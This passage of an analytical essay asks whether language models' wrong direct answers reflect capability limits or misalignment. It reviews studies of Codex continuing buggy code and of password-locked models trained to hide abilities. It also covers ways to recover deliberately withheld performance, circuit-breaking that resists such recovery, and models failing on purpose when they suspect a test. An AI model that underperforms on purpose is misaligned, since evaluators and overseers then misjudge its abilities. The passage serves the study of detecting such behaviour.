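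The method closed only 11% of the gap for four distilled models, which learn by imitating solutions from a stronger model. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use operations it already has, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the vectors they found for the distilled models may have been poor.

The 76% average combines stronger results on easy problems with weaker results on hard ones. For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the method closed about 90% of the gap on GSM8K but only 49 to 60% on the two sets of competition problems. The reasoning model ran alongside the base model and determined when to step in and which operation to use. When the researchers chose the operation at random, they recovered only 20 to 28% of the gap on the models they tested. One could reasonably count knowing when to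 use an operation as part of the ability to reason, just as playing chess well requires knowing when to move a piece as well as how it moves.

Other results that Venhoff and colleagues cite also suggest that small changes are enough to improve reasoning. In one study, training on a single well-chosen example markedly improved a model's reasoning. In another, a very small adjustment to the weights recovered 73 to 90% of a reasoning model's performance. These changes are too small to teach much mathematics, but they could easily change how a model starts its answer and whether it checks its work.

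If timing is what training adds, making a model think longer should not always help. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested forcing a model to keep reasoning when it was about to stop. Venhoff and colleagues cite that work alongside studies in which longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

The prompts, the choice of first token, the added vectors and the training all change what a model writes before it answers. None of the results shows the same model reaching the right number without writing anything first. A defender of the computation account can therefore accept that the model already had a tendency to write out steps and that a few words were enough to draw it out.

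## Cases where an ability was present and went unused

If a model has an ability but isn't using it, it should fail under one prompt and succeed under another while using the same layers and writing no extra steps. Researchers who study elicitation have found one case close to this and deliberately built many others. None of them set out to explain chain of thought, but their models are examples of unused ability that can help in judging failed direct answers.

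### Codex after buggy examples

Chen and colleagues devised the elicitability test for an experiment with 158 HumanEval problems, each of which describes a Python function and comes with tests. For 30 of the problems, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug, the kind that often runs without an error message but gives a wrong answer. One function, for example, should list the planets between two given planets. The buggy version works for Mercury and Uranus, but for Earth and Mercury it returns nothing instead of Venus, because it assumes that the first planet is nearer the Sun.

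Codex models of several sizes then tried all 158 problems. Some prompts began with three other problems and their solutions, which were either all correct or all subtly buggy, and some had no examples. Some prompts also included a comment before the new problem with an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. The sampling temperature was 0.2, a low setting that keeps a model close to its most probable output.

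Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when the examples were correct, and the gap grew with model size. Adding a comment that told the model to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap.

Extra serial computation cannot explain this gap. Both kinds of prompt contain three problems with finished solutions, and after either one the model writes the function without first working anything out in text. The network has the same layers in both cases. The correct examples solve other problems, so they don't contain the answer. The main difference is the quality of the code that the model is continuing, and a model that imitates its context will write bad code after bad examples.

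The growth with size is weaker evidence than it looks, because the small models' scores could not fall far. A 12-million-parameter Codex solved 2.0% of HumanEval problems in a single attempt, while the 12-billion-parameter version solved 28.8%.

Chen and colleagues worried most that they might have found a robustness failure. If the buggy examples were unlike anything in the training data, the model might have been unable to write good code after such a prompt. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because public code contains plenty of mistakes and they had chosen common ones, such as counting one step too far. They also assumed, without testing it, that light fine-tuning could teach the model to recognise a request for correct code.

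In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave code models unfinished functions that contained a bug. In one problem, the given lines subtract each transaction from a bank balance instead of adding it. CodeGen-2B, a code model with two billion parameters, solved 54.9% of problems when the given lines were correct and 3.1% when they contained a bug. With no given lines, it solved 9.3%.

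The model therefore did better with no opening than with a faulty one. But this comparison is harder to interpret than the one with Codex. A faulty opening becomes part of the program, so the model has to work around it, which can be difficult or impossible. Without an opening, the model also makes more passes, because it writes the whole function itself. In the bank example, it changed its continuation in response to the bug, but the program still failed, which looks more like confusion than imitation. Codex had an easier task because the bugs were in other functions, which it could have ignored. The robustness explanation is therefore less likely for Codex, though the experiment does not rule it out.

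### Models with a password

Natural cases like this are rare, and it is hard to be sure that the ability was really there. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, therefore trained models to hide abilities that they were known to have. Each model learned from two kinds of example:

- a question with no password or a wrong one, followed by the answer of a much weaker model
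- the same kind of question with the right password before and after it, followed by a good answer

The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" A 7-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained this password. Four in five of the bad training examples contained a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish."

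The wrong passwords also control for the effect of extra tokens, since they add tokens to the prompt just as the right password does, but the model still answers badly. On MMLU, where the model gives only the letter of its choice, the right password adds no serial computation. The network can evidently find the better answer in a single pass, and training has taught it not to do so without the password.

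Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden performance without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as programming and competition mathematics, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of it. Recovery on MMLU without written steps took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. Training on one subject often restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

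The lock was fragile in other ways. A few demonstrations from the weak model slightly improved the locked model's answers on two of the four main tasks, even though the demonstrations were no better than the answers it was already giving. Small networks trained with the lock from the start, rather than fine-tuned to have it later, needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but the number was still small.

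Recovery failed, or stopped short, when the training signal was poor:

- **Mediocre demonstrations.** Examples from Llama 7B, a weaker model, lifted the locked model above Llama 7B's own level, but often left it far below its performance with the password, however many examples it saw.
- **Demonstrations the model could not imitate well.** When the task was to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, training on reference explanations left a large gap. Training on answers from the strong model that the locked model had learned to copy worked much better.
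- **No demonstrations.** Reinforcement learning recovered most of the programming ability. It did much worse on competition mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the model then produced almost no correct solutions to reward.

### Which methods recover a hidden ability

*The Elicitation Game* (Felix Hofstätter, Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for recovering hidden abilities in models of this kind. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning both worked, though only fine-tuning worked on programming. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the network's internal vectors, failed to recover the abilities.

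Le and colleagues ran a new comparison on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using school science questions. The table gives the share of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy that each method closed, from the lowest model average to the highest:

| Method | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 90 to 103% |
| Setting an internal value to its unlocked level | 94 to 101% |
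| Setting the same value to zero | 6 to 101% |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 0 to 3% |

The second method, which Le and colleagues call reference-grafting, gives the clearest view of what a withheld ability can look like inside a network. They average the internal vectors in the locked state and in the unlocked state, and take the direction v, of length one, that leads from one average to the other. They then replace each internal vector h in a few layers with

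h − (h · v)v + t v

Here h · v is the vector's current position along v, and t is the average position in the unlocked state. The edit therefore moves the vector to t along v and changes nothing else about it. In one model, the locked state was at −28 and the unlocked state at +68. Accuracy stayed at the locked level until the edit had covered about 60% of that distance, then rose sharply.

The value of t is the same for every question, so it cannot contain any answers. The model writes no extra tokens and its weights do not change. If one number per layer restores nearly all the lost accuracy, the network must already have been able to find the answers with the layers it had.

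*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) reports recovering ability by removing computation. The researchers prompted ordinary models to give wrong answers, then set the output of selected attention heads to zero at the last token before the answer. This raised MMLU accuracy from about 24% to 53% in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from about 27% to 65% in Qwen3-32B. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen heads did not help.

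Scoring below chance can also reveal that a model is deliberately answering wrongly. When prompted to underperform, the Mistral model got 16.5% of the ARC-Challenge science questions right, although guessing among four options gives about 25%. Le and colleagues got a more extreme result by using reinforcement learning to make a small model fail whenever the prompt suggested a test. It scored 4% with that hint and 85% without it. To avoid the right answer so consistently, a model has to be able to tell which answer is right. GPT-3's answer of 8 to the juggler question is not similar evidence, because a model can get a wrong number in many ways without knowing the right one.

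How well these methods work varies between experiments. Niyigaba and colleagues tested two of the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released. On one, full fine-tuning reached only 17.8% accuracy, while putting five solved examples in the prompt reached 51.4%. Starting the model's reply with words that committed it to the correct answer reached 50.3%. This conflicts with the strong fine-tuning results in the other two papers. One possible reason is the amount of data. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only four demonstrations in their tests on prompted models. If they did the same here, they used far fewer than the few hundred that Greenblatt and colleagues needed for multiple-choice questions.

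*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that adding a one-sentence request to the prompt reduced Llama-3.3-70B's underperformance on questions about hazardous knowledge more than steering did. One kind of steering vector barely changed the underperformance, and another recovered part of the ability.

### How failed direct answers compare

A little training or a small edit usually fixes these planted cases, and the model then answers correctly without writing anything extra. The same methods don't fix many other failures to answer directly. Mistral 7B appears in both kinds of experiment. After Greenblatt and colleagues had locked it on MMLU, training on a few hundred answers restored most of its performance. But answer-only fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of word problems still left it far below its GSM8K score with written steps, and GPT-2 Small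 failed completely at nine-digit multiplication after similar training.

An ability locked in the same way should have come back much sooner. This counts against the stronger form of the withheld-effort account, but the comparison has weaknesses.

One limitation is that the password locks are artificial. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models may follow a simple rule of answering well with the password and badly without it, while an ability hidden for other reasons may depend on context in more complicated ways. They had also trained the models specifically to do the tasks well, which may have made the good answers unusually easy to recover. A model that learned a skill from ordinary text and never used it in short answers might need many more examples to start using it there. The researchers therefore consider their results less informative about unintentional failures to use an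 ability than about deliberate ones.

Failed elicitation also doesn't prove that an ability is absent. Le and colleagues added a second defence called circuit-breaking, which trains the network to scramble its internal vectors whenever the password is missing. Fine-tuning and reference-grafting then closed at most 19% of the gap. Accuracy with the password was still within four points of the original level, and removing the added weights brought back the ordinary lock, so the ability was still there. Someone without the password who had tried only those methods could have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability. This resistance varies, as Niyigaba and colleagues got 58.4% from full fine-tuning on one released circuit-broken model, about twice what the same method achieved on its plain password-locked counterpart.

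Quick recovery is therefore much stronger evidence that an ability was present than slow recovery is that it was absent. Absence becomes more likely when several different methods fail even with plentiful, good training data. The data for nine-digit multiplication were plentiful and good, but standard training can still miss a solution that the network could represent.

The planted abilities also differ from the one in dispute. These studies mostly locked the ability to answer knowledge questions, write programs or do mathematics with written working, and none tested a model that had first learned to do long calculations in a single pass. The GPT-2 Small that learned to multiply without writing out its working is such a model, and someone could lock that ability behind a password and count how many answer-only examples it takes to recover it. If a few hundred were enough, the same network's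 failure after answer-only training would be much stronger evidence that the ability had never been there. If recovery took hundreds of thousands, slow learning on this kind of task would be weak evidence about whether a model already had the ability.

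## What the computation account means for calling a failure misalignment

The researchers who locked abilities behind passwords knew that the abilities were there. With an ordinary model nobody knows this in advance, so anyone applying the elicitability test has to go by whether some prompt or light training gets the model to succeed. If any successful prompt counts, the test leads to a strange conclusion about the past:

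1. If a change of prompt gets a model to do a task, the model was capable of the task all along.
2. Asking for steps gets large models to solve arithmetic problems that they get wrong when they answer directly.
3. So these models were capable of the right answers before anyone thought of asking for steps.
4. They could also tell that someone who sets an arithmetic problem wants the right answer.
5. A model is misaligned if it gives a worse answer than one it is capable of and can tell that the user wants the better one.
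6. Therefore every large model that answered arithmetic badly before 2022 was misaligned.

This is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument whose conclusion seems so wrong that one of the steps leading to it must be faulty.

Some people might accept that GPT-3 was misaligned. Chen and colleagues already thought that Codex was continuing text rather than trying to help, and they describe a fully aligned code model as one that always writes the best code it can. By that standard, GPT-3's poor arithmetic was one symptom of its misalignment.

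But the same reasoning applies to every better prompt. PaLM 2-L solved about eight more GSM8K problems in a hundred with the prompt "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" than with "Let's think step by step". It would therefore count as misaligned on those extra problems under the second prompt, even though it was writing out its steps. Models in use today would also count as misaligned wherever a prompt that nobody has discovered yet would improve their answers, so the label would mean little more than that someone later found a better phrase.

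The conclusion also fits badly with the test's purpose, which was to find problems that greater capability would not fix. If GPT-5.5's near-perfect scores without written steps are roughly reliable, they suggest that direct arithmetic does improve with capability.

### Which step is wrong

The first step is false as it stands. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, give the example of a prompt that tells a model to output 57 whatever the user asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model correctly answers 57, but nobody would conclude that it can add, because the prompt supplied the answer.

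The Codex paper's clause about harnessing latent capabilities excludes cases like this from misalignment. A successful prompt shows that the model already had an ability only if the prompt didn't supply something the model needed and lacked. If the computation account is right, "Let's think step by step" supplies extra forward passes, so its success shows only that early models could reach the right answers after a hundred or so passes.

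For this reply to hold, it is enough that the model's own weights do not solve the problem in one pass and that a little training would not change this. The reply does not need a proof that no network of that size could do so, so it is unaffected by the objection that the theorems only apply to very long inputs. It also holds if the learnability account is right and the model had enough layers but never learned to use them for the task. It fails only if the model could have produced the right number without writing anything first, as the stronger form of the withheld-effort account requires.

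The reply also doesn't apply to most other gains from prompting. Correct examples for Codex and the right password for a locked model add no serial computation, so a lack of it cannot explain the earlier failures.

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes another example, an experiment by Hu and Frank on whether language models are sensitive to subject-verb agreement. One method was to ask a model which sentence was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". The other was to compare the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. The second method often gave better results. The model wrote no reasoning in either case, so missing steps don't explain why it did worse when asked for a judgement.

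Success with filler tokens or a repeated prompt shows that the model had enough layers for the task, but not that it could have solved the task without the extra token positions.

### Two accounts of what "capable" means

One traditional answer in philosophy is that a person can do something if they would succeed if they tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to language models, proposing that a model has a capability if there are some conditions, such as a certain prompt and way of choosing tokens, in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries".

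Trying does not require a will here. A model tries to add if adding is the best explanation of its output. Harding and Sharadin propose a test with two parts:

- If someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, the output should change.
- If someone changes the input in a way that does not matter, the output should stay the same.

A test using the juggler question could raise the number of balls from 16 to 24, then replace the juggler with a clown. A model that always answered 8 would fail the first part, while one that changed its answer from 8 to 12 and kept it after the swap to a clown would pass both. Its answers would still be wrong, since a quarter of 24 is 6, but they would be either failed attempts at the problem or successful attempts at an easier one, and we would need more variations to tell which.

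Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to prompting. They write that solved examples can get a model to try the task instead of doing something else, while step-by-step prompting affects only how likely the model is to succeed when it tries. If so, a model that gives a wrong direct answer was already trying, and "think step by step" is not a request for effort. Harding and Sharadin do not test their claim, which fits arithmetic better than the puzzles with hidden grammars, where writing steps seems to change the model's method.

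However, their account does not imply that GPT-3 is incapable of solving the juggler problem. The prompt is one of the conditions that may vary, so reliable success with step-by-step prompting is enough for what they call a generic ability. They distinguish this from a model's ability under the conditions in which people use it. For example, if a perfect filter blocked every harmful reply, the model would keep its generic ability to write such replies but lack the ability as deployed. Similarly, a model whose prompt leaves room only for a number can lack an arithmetic ability as deployed while keeping the generic one.

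Millière and Rathkopf reach a similar verdict by separating competence from performance. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard for success at a task. Competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Among the outside factors that can hide a competence, they include a "test-time computational bottleneck", a limit on how much computation a model can do when it answers. They compare this to a student who can't solve a problem in their head but solves it immediately with pen and paper. They think the gap between scores with and without steps shows that direct answers can leave latent capabilities unexpressed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction and includes output constraints among the factors that affect performance.

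Both accounts appear to support the third step of the reductio, where "capable" means that the model could succeed under better conditions, as early models could. But in the fifth step, "capable" has to mean that the model could have given the better answer in the situation it was in, because the test in the Codex paper is whether the model was capable of outputting A *instead*. The student who fails at mental arithmetic is capable only in the first sense, so we wouldn't say they withheld the answer.

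So the people most willing to say a model has the ability give little support for calling its failure misalignment. Harding and Sharadin hold that the model was trying both times, and Millière and Rathkopf attribute the failure to something other than a lack of competence.

### When the model has to answer at once

Whether the model could have done better "instead" depends on what it was free to do. In the direct conditions of the tests by Kojima and colleagues and by Kurtulush, the model had almost no room to work through the problem. The user would have preferred only the right number, given immediately, and the model's success with steps is not evidence that it could have done that. These conditions therefore give the strongest case for attributing the failure to a limit of capability.

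The computation account supports only a presumption that the failure isn't misalignment. If a better-arranged prompt or training on a few hundred answers without written steps were enough to make the model answer correctly, the model would already have had the ability, and the failure could count as misalignment.

The model may also have been able to give a better reply than a wrong number. If the format allows words, many users would prefer "I can't work this out without writing it down" to a confident mistake. The model can write that sentence without a long calculation if it can tell that its guess is poor, which may sometimes be possible. When PaLM-2 L answered $60 to the problem about the glasses, its confidence by Wang and Zhou's measure was only 0.03. A model that states such an answer as fact could be misaligned for failing to express doubt, even if it could not have found the right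 number. GPT-3 could not express doubt in the juggler example because its prompt left room only for a number.

### When the model could have written steps but did not

Now suppose a user asks the juggler question with no restriction on the form of the reply, and the model answers "8". The user would have preferred a longer reply, with two short steps followed by 4, and nothing prevented the model from writing it. A lack of serial computation may explain the wrong number but does not excuse it, because the model would have had that computation if it had written the steps.

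Wang and Zhou's experiments suggest that many pre-trained models could solve problems step by step without a special prompt, since worked solutions often began with one of the ten most probable first tokens. Condition (a) of the test therefore holds for many of these failures. The models could work through the problem but didn't do so by default, so whether these failures count as misalignment depends on condition (b), whether the model could tell what the user wanted.

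It is less obvious that users would prefer a longer reply with working than that they would prefer a correct bare number. Most people who set a problem want the right answer, but they may also care about length, delay and cost. Someone who asks for 12 × 4 has no use for four sentences of working. For the short reply to count as misalignment, the longer one has to be better for the user overall, and the model has to be able to tell when it is. One could test the second condition with pairs of requests, such as a figure for an invoice and a rough guess for a conversation, and see whether the model can sort them by how much care the user wants. Light fine-tuning on the sorting task would be fair, since the test for misalignment allows it.

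Part of the reductio therefore still holds. An early model that answered an open arithmetic question immediately and wrongly may well have been misaligned under the Codex paper's definition. But this conclusion is much less absurd than the original one, because it concerns a specific bad habit that a few words in the prompt can often correct.

People still disagree about whether a bad habit counts as misalignment. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, summarised the Codex paper in his Alignment Newsletter. He liked the experiment with buggy examples because it seemed to capture what people fear from dangerous AI systems, which is that they would "know" how to do what we want but not be "motivated" to do it.

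A reader objected that this language implied more agency than the evidence supported. The reader saw GPT-3 as more like a simulator of the processes that produce text. It had learned to find the most probable continuation, so continuing buggy code with more bugs was intended behaviour. People who got good results from it had learned to treat it as a "prompt continuation engine" rather than an assistant that works out what they mean.

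Shah replied that he had not meant to attribute goals to Codex, just as one can say that Google Maps knows about traffic patterns without thinking that it wants anything. By "not motivated" he meant that the model had no motivation to help, which does not imply that it had a motivation to do something else. He also did not think the training objective was an excuse, because he cared whether the model solved his problem.

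If Shah is right, a habit of answering too soon can be misalignment without any hidden motive. The reader's description predicts the same behaviour and also explains why a change of prompt fixes it so easily. The two descriptions differ mainly in what they call the behaviour. But Shah's also requires that the model know how to do the task, and a model that has to answer at once doesn't meet that requirement if its weights can't do the calculation in one pass. The original reductio therefore still fails, even with his broad use of "motivated".

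### When the model stops too early

In a third case, the model starts to work through the problem but stops too soon. It might write that half of 16 is 8, so there are 8 golf balls, and then give 8 as its answer. If a length limit cut the text off, the model was as constrained as one that had to answer at once. If the model ended the text itself, the question is whether continuing would have helped.

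More computation would sometimes help. Millière and Rathkopf cite work by Muennighoff and colleagues in which a larger budget of thinking tokens raised scores on hard mathematics and science questions. But GPT-4o had trouble with the ten vehicle labels because it relied on a faulty rule, and applying the same rule at greater length would not have helped.

If continuing would have helped, condition (a) holds. The model had begun to work on the problem, which suggests that it could tell what the user wanted, but it may have failed to recognize that it had not finished. One could test this by showing it the unfinished solution and asking whether 8 is the number of blue golf balls or of all golf balls. If it reliably identified the gap but still kept stopping there, the case for misalignment would be fairly strong. If it did not identify the gap, the early stop would be an ordinary mistake in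 reasoning.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, uses a method that could help find the step that goes wrong. It measures a model's accuracy on a step when the model is given no earlier results, correct ones, or false ones. For the juggler problem, one could tell the model that there are 8 golf balls. If it then answered 4 nearly every time, it could do the last halving and had left it out. If it answered 5 when told there were 10 golf balls, it was using the supplied figure. But supplying a result also shortens the calculation, so a good score would not show that the model could do both halvings in a single pass.

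A single early stop is weak evidence of misalignment. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed question "an observation rather than a diagnosis", since the cause may be an unlucky sample, ambiguous wording or a fault in the program that reads the answer. The paper recommends judging capability from groups of similar questions, and the same applies to misalignment. A model that stops after the first halving in 90 of 100 similar problems does so habitually, while 3 such stops in 100 are probably occasional mistakes.

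### Is the written text part of the system?

One objection to this argument is that it separates the model from its own writing. We say that people can do long division if they can do it on paper. A model uses its chain of thought as people use paper, so we should also say that it can solve a problem if it can do so with written steps.

Comparing the model to a person without paper arguably understates how much it depends on written steps. A person without paper can still hold a thought and go back to it, but a standard transformer can only get a result from its last layer back to its first by writing a token, so its text is closer to working memory than to a notepad.

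But the objection concerns what the model can do when it is allowed to write, and in the forced condition the experimenter doesn't allow it. Someone who can do long division on paper but fails in an exam that bans paper has not refused to do it. If the text is part of the system, a prompt that demands only a number tests the system with a part missing. In the other two kinds of case, the model is allowed to write, and the argument already treats the writing as something the model could have done.

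Redrawing the boundary of "the model" does not settle the dispute. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. On this definition, the loop that picks a token, appends it and runs the network again is scaffolding around the model. Taken alone, this boundary would mean that no model could write a sentence. They avoid that result by letting the scaffolding vary when they judge what a model can do, and they call the boundary largely a matter of convention. As a rule of thumb, they treat a feature as part of the model if it stays the same in every evaluation. Permission to write steps differs between the two conditions here, so by this rule it is part of the conditions rather than the model.

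### Could a lack of computation excuse any failure?

A longer calculation might have prevented almost any mistake. Someone could therefore excuse Codex's buggy code, or a false claim about a medicine, by saying the model needed more forward passes. If that excuse always worked, no failure would count as misalignment.

One safeguard is to state the budget. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts problems by how likely a model is to solve them under a limit on computation. A problem is within the model's capability if the probability of success is at least some threshold δ, and practically impossible if it falls below a tiny value ε. Problems in between are at the frontier of what the model is learning. With the budget b written as a number of tokens, the condition for a capability becomes

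P(correct answer, with at most b tokens written) ≥ δ

Kurtulush's results for Qwen-2.5-32B show how much b matters. On GSM8K problems with four to six calculations, the model was right 18.0% of the time with a 32-token limit and 91.5% of the time with a 2,048-token limit. If δ is 80%, the model is capable of these problems as a group at the larger budget but not at the smaller one.

A lack of computation can excuse a failure only if the failed answer had less computation than the successful one. Stating the computation budget for each answer shows whether it did. This excuse doesn't cover Codex's extra bugs, because the answers containing them did not have less computation.

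The excuse must also fit the pattern of failures. A shortage of serial computation should hurt long calculations more than short ones, and the errors should not disappear when someone changes the tone of the prompt. A model that adds correctly for one user and wrongly for another, with the same numbers and the same room to write, must be failing for some other reason. Wrong facts are harder to judge, because Gekhman and colleagues found that written reasoning let models recall some single facts that 100 direct attempts had missed. A shortage of computation may therefore explain a wrong fact, but that claim needs evidence of this kind.

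Millière and Rathkopf face the opposite worry, that if a failure at a small budget never counts against a competence, one could credit a model with almost any competence by imagining a larger budget. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary program, UNIFORM, that picks every token at random. UNIFORM could produce any text that a language model writes by luck, but it has hardly any real abilities. Harding and Sharadin therefore require reliable success. A stated budget adds a second restriction, because it rules out abilities that would appear only after more writing than anyone would allow.

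### Models with adjustable thinking

With GPT-3, the user's prompt largely determined whether the model wrote steps. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write long chains of thought by default, and whoever runs such a model can control how many thinking tokens it writes. Millière and Rathkopf warn against treating a failure at a low setting as reliable evidence of incompetence, because the same model may solve the same problem when it can write for longer. To decide whether the failure is misalignment, one also has to know who chose the length:

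- **A person sets a low limit.** If the limit also covers the visible reply, the model is in the forced condition, and responsibility for the shortage lies with whoever set the limit.
- **A person turns off the separate thinking phase only.** The model can still put its working in the visible reply. If it gives a bare wrong number, it has failed to use room that it had.
- **Other software picks the length before the model sees the question.** The model is no freer than under a limit set by a person. A fault in how the software judges difficulty may be a fault of the product, but it is not evidence about what the model would have chosen.
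- **The model decides when to stop.** A short chain of thought is then its own behaviour, and the questions about early stopping apply in full.

When a model chooses how much to write, researchers can compare the lengths of its answers to different requests. Suppose two sets of problems differ only in subject and need the same number of dependent steps, but the model writes 900 tokens on the first set and 60 on the second, where it makes more mistakes. Too little serial computation could explain the mistakes, but not why the model wrote less. The model may have learned that the second subject usually gets short answers, or its training may have taught it to do worse on that subject. One way to distinguish these possibilities is to ask explicitly for full working on the second set and see whether the difference disappears.

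Some experimental models can compute for longer without writing more. Millière and Rathkopf describe one, Huginn-0125, by Geiping and colleagues, which refines its internal vectors repeatedly before it produces each token. In one example, someone makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and then needs bigger jars, and the model must say which was too big. After a few iterations it favors "jars", and after more it favors the right answer, "glow sticks". The prompt and weights stay the same and the model writes no steps, so the improvement can't come from a hint in the prompt or a change in the written reasoning. If a person sets the number of iterations too low, the model can't avoid the resulting failure by computing for longer. If the model chose the number itself, it could stop too early, and its text would not show that it had.

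Whether a wrong answer counts as misalignment can also depend on the model. GPT-3 may have been unable to work out the number of blue golf balls in a single pass. A model that solves nearly every nested arithmetic problem without written steps almost certainly can, so if it answered 8, too few layers would be a poor explanation. An investigator would look first at the prompt, the sampling and what the model had learned to do in that context.

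### Four checks on a wrong answer

Four checks summarise these considerations. The first is whether the model was free to write steps. If it was, the failure lies in its default behaviour, and the next question is whether it could tell what the user wanted. If it was not, the other three checks help show whether it could have answered correctly without steps.

The second check is how accuracy changes with serial depth, the number of dependent steps in a problem. If direct answers get much worse as depth grows while worked answers hardly change, the model probably can't do the longer calculations in a single pass. The cause could be that it has too few layers or that it never learned to use them, but either would count as a limit on its current capability.

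The third is answer-only fine-tuning, which raises the question of how much training is too much. The Codex paper allows any amount of data far smaller than the amount used in pre-training. That limit is now too generous, because a dataset well within it can be large enough to teach a model new skills. Deng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 378,000 word problems, which is enough for a model to learn new skills. Even at 100 tokens each, those problems come to less than 40 million tokens, while pre-training a modern model takes trillions.

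Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as strictly a different model, so its success is only indirect evidence about the original. That evidence is useful when the tuning takes very little computation compared with the original training. They also suggest measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the amount of fine-tuning it takes. One could plot accuracy against the number of training examples instead of choosing a cut-off. A jump in accuracy after only a few examples would be especially good evidence of an existing ability if accuracy also rose on kinds of problem that were not in the training set.

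The fourth check is to replace the steps with filler such as dots. If the model then answers correctly, it had enough layers, so a lack of serial depth did not cause the failure. If it still answers wrongly, the result is less informative, because many models have never learned to use filler.

Suppose that, under Kurtulush's limit of 32 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B fails a GSM8K problem that requires five calculations, but solves it when it can write out the steps. Nobody has run all four checks on this model, so most of the results in the table come from other models on GSM8K. These results favour a capability limit over misalignment, though they do not show that every network of this size would fail. The filler result is the weakest evidence, because LaMDA gained little even from real steps. The most useful experiment still to run is fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a few hundred answers without steps.

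| Check | Question | Result | What it suggests here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to write | Could the model have written out steps? | No, the limit was 32 tokens | The failure was not a bad default |
| Effect of serial depth | Do direct answers get worse with more calculations, while worked answers hold up? | Yes. Qwen-2.5-32B fell from 53.8% on two or three calculations to 18.0% on four to six. With steps, it scored 94.8% and 91.5% | The model probably can't do five calculations in one pass |
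| Answer-only fine-tuning | Does a little training on bare answers close the gap? | Not tested with a few hundred examples. Mistral 7B reached only 38% after training on 378,000 problems, compared with 68% when it learned to write steps | Most of the missing ability was probably not there already |
| Filler control | Do dots help as much as steps? | No. LaMDA scored 6.5% without dots, 6.4% with them and 14.3% with steps | Weak evidence that extra positions alone are not enough |
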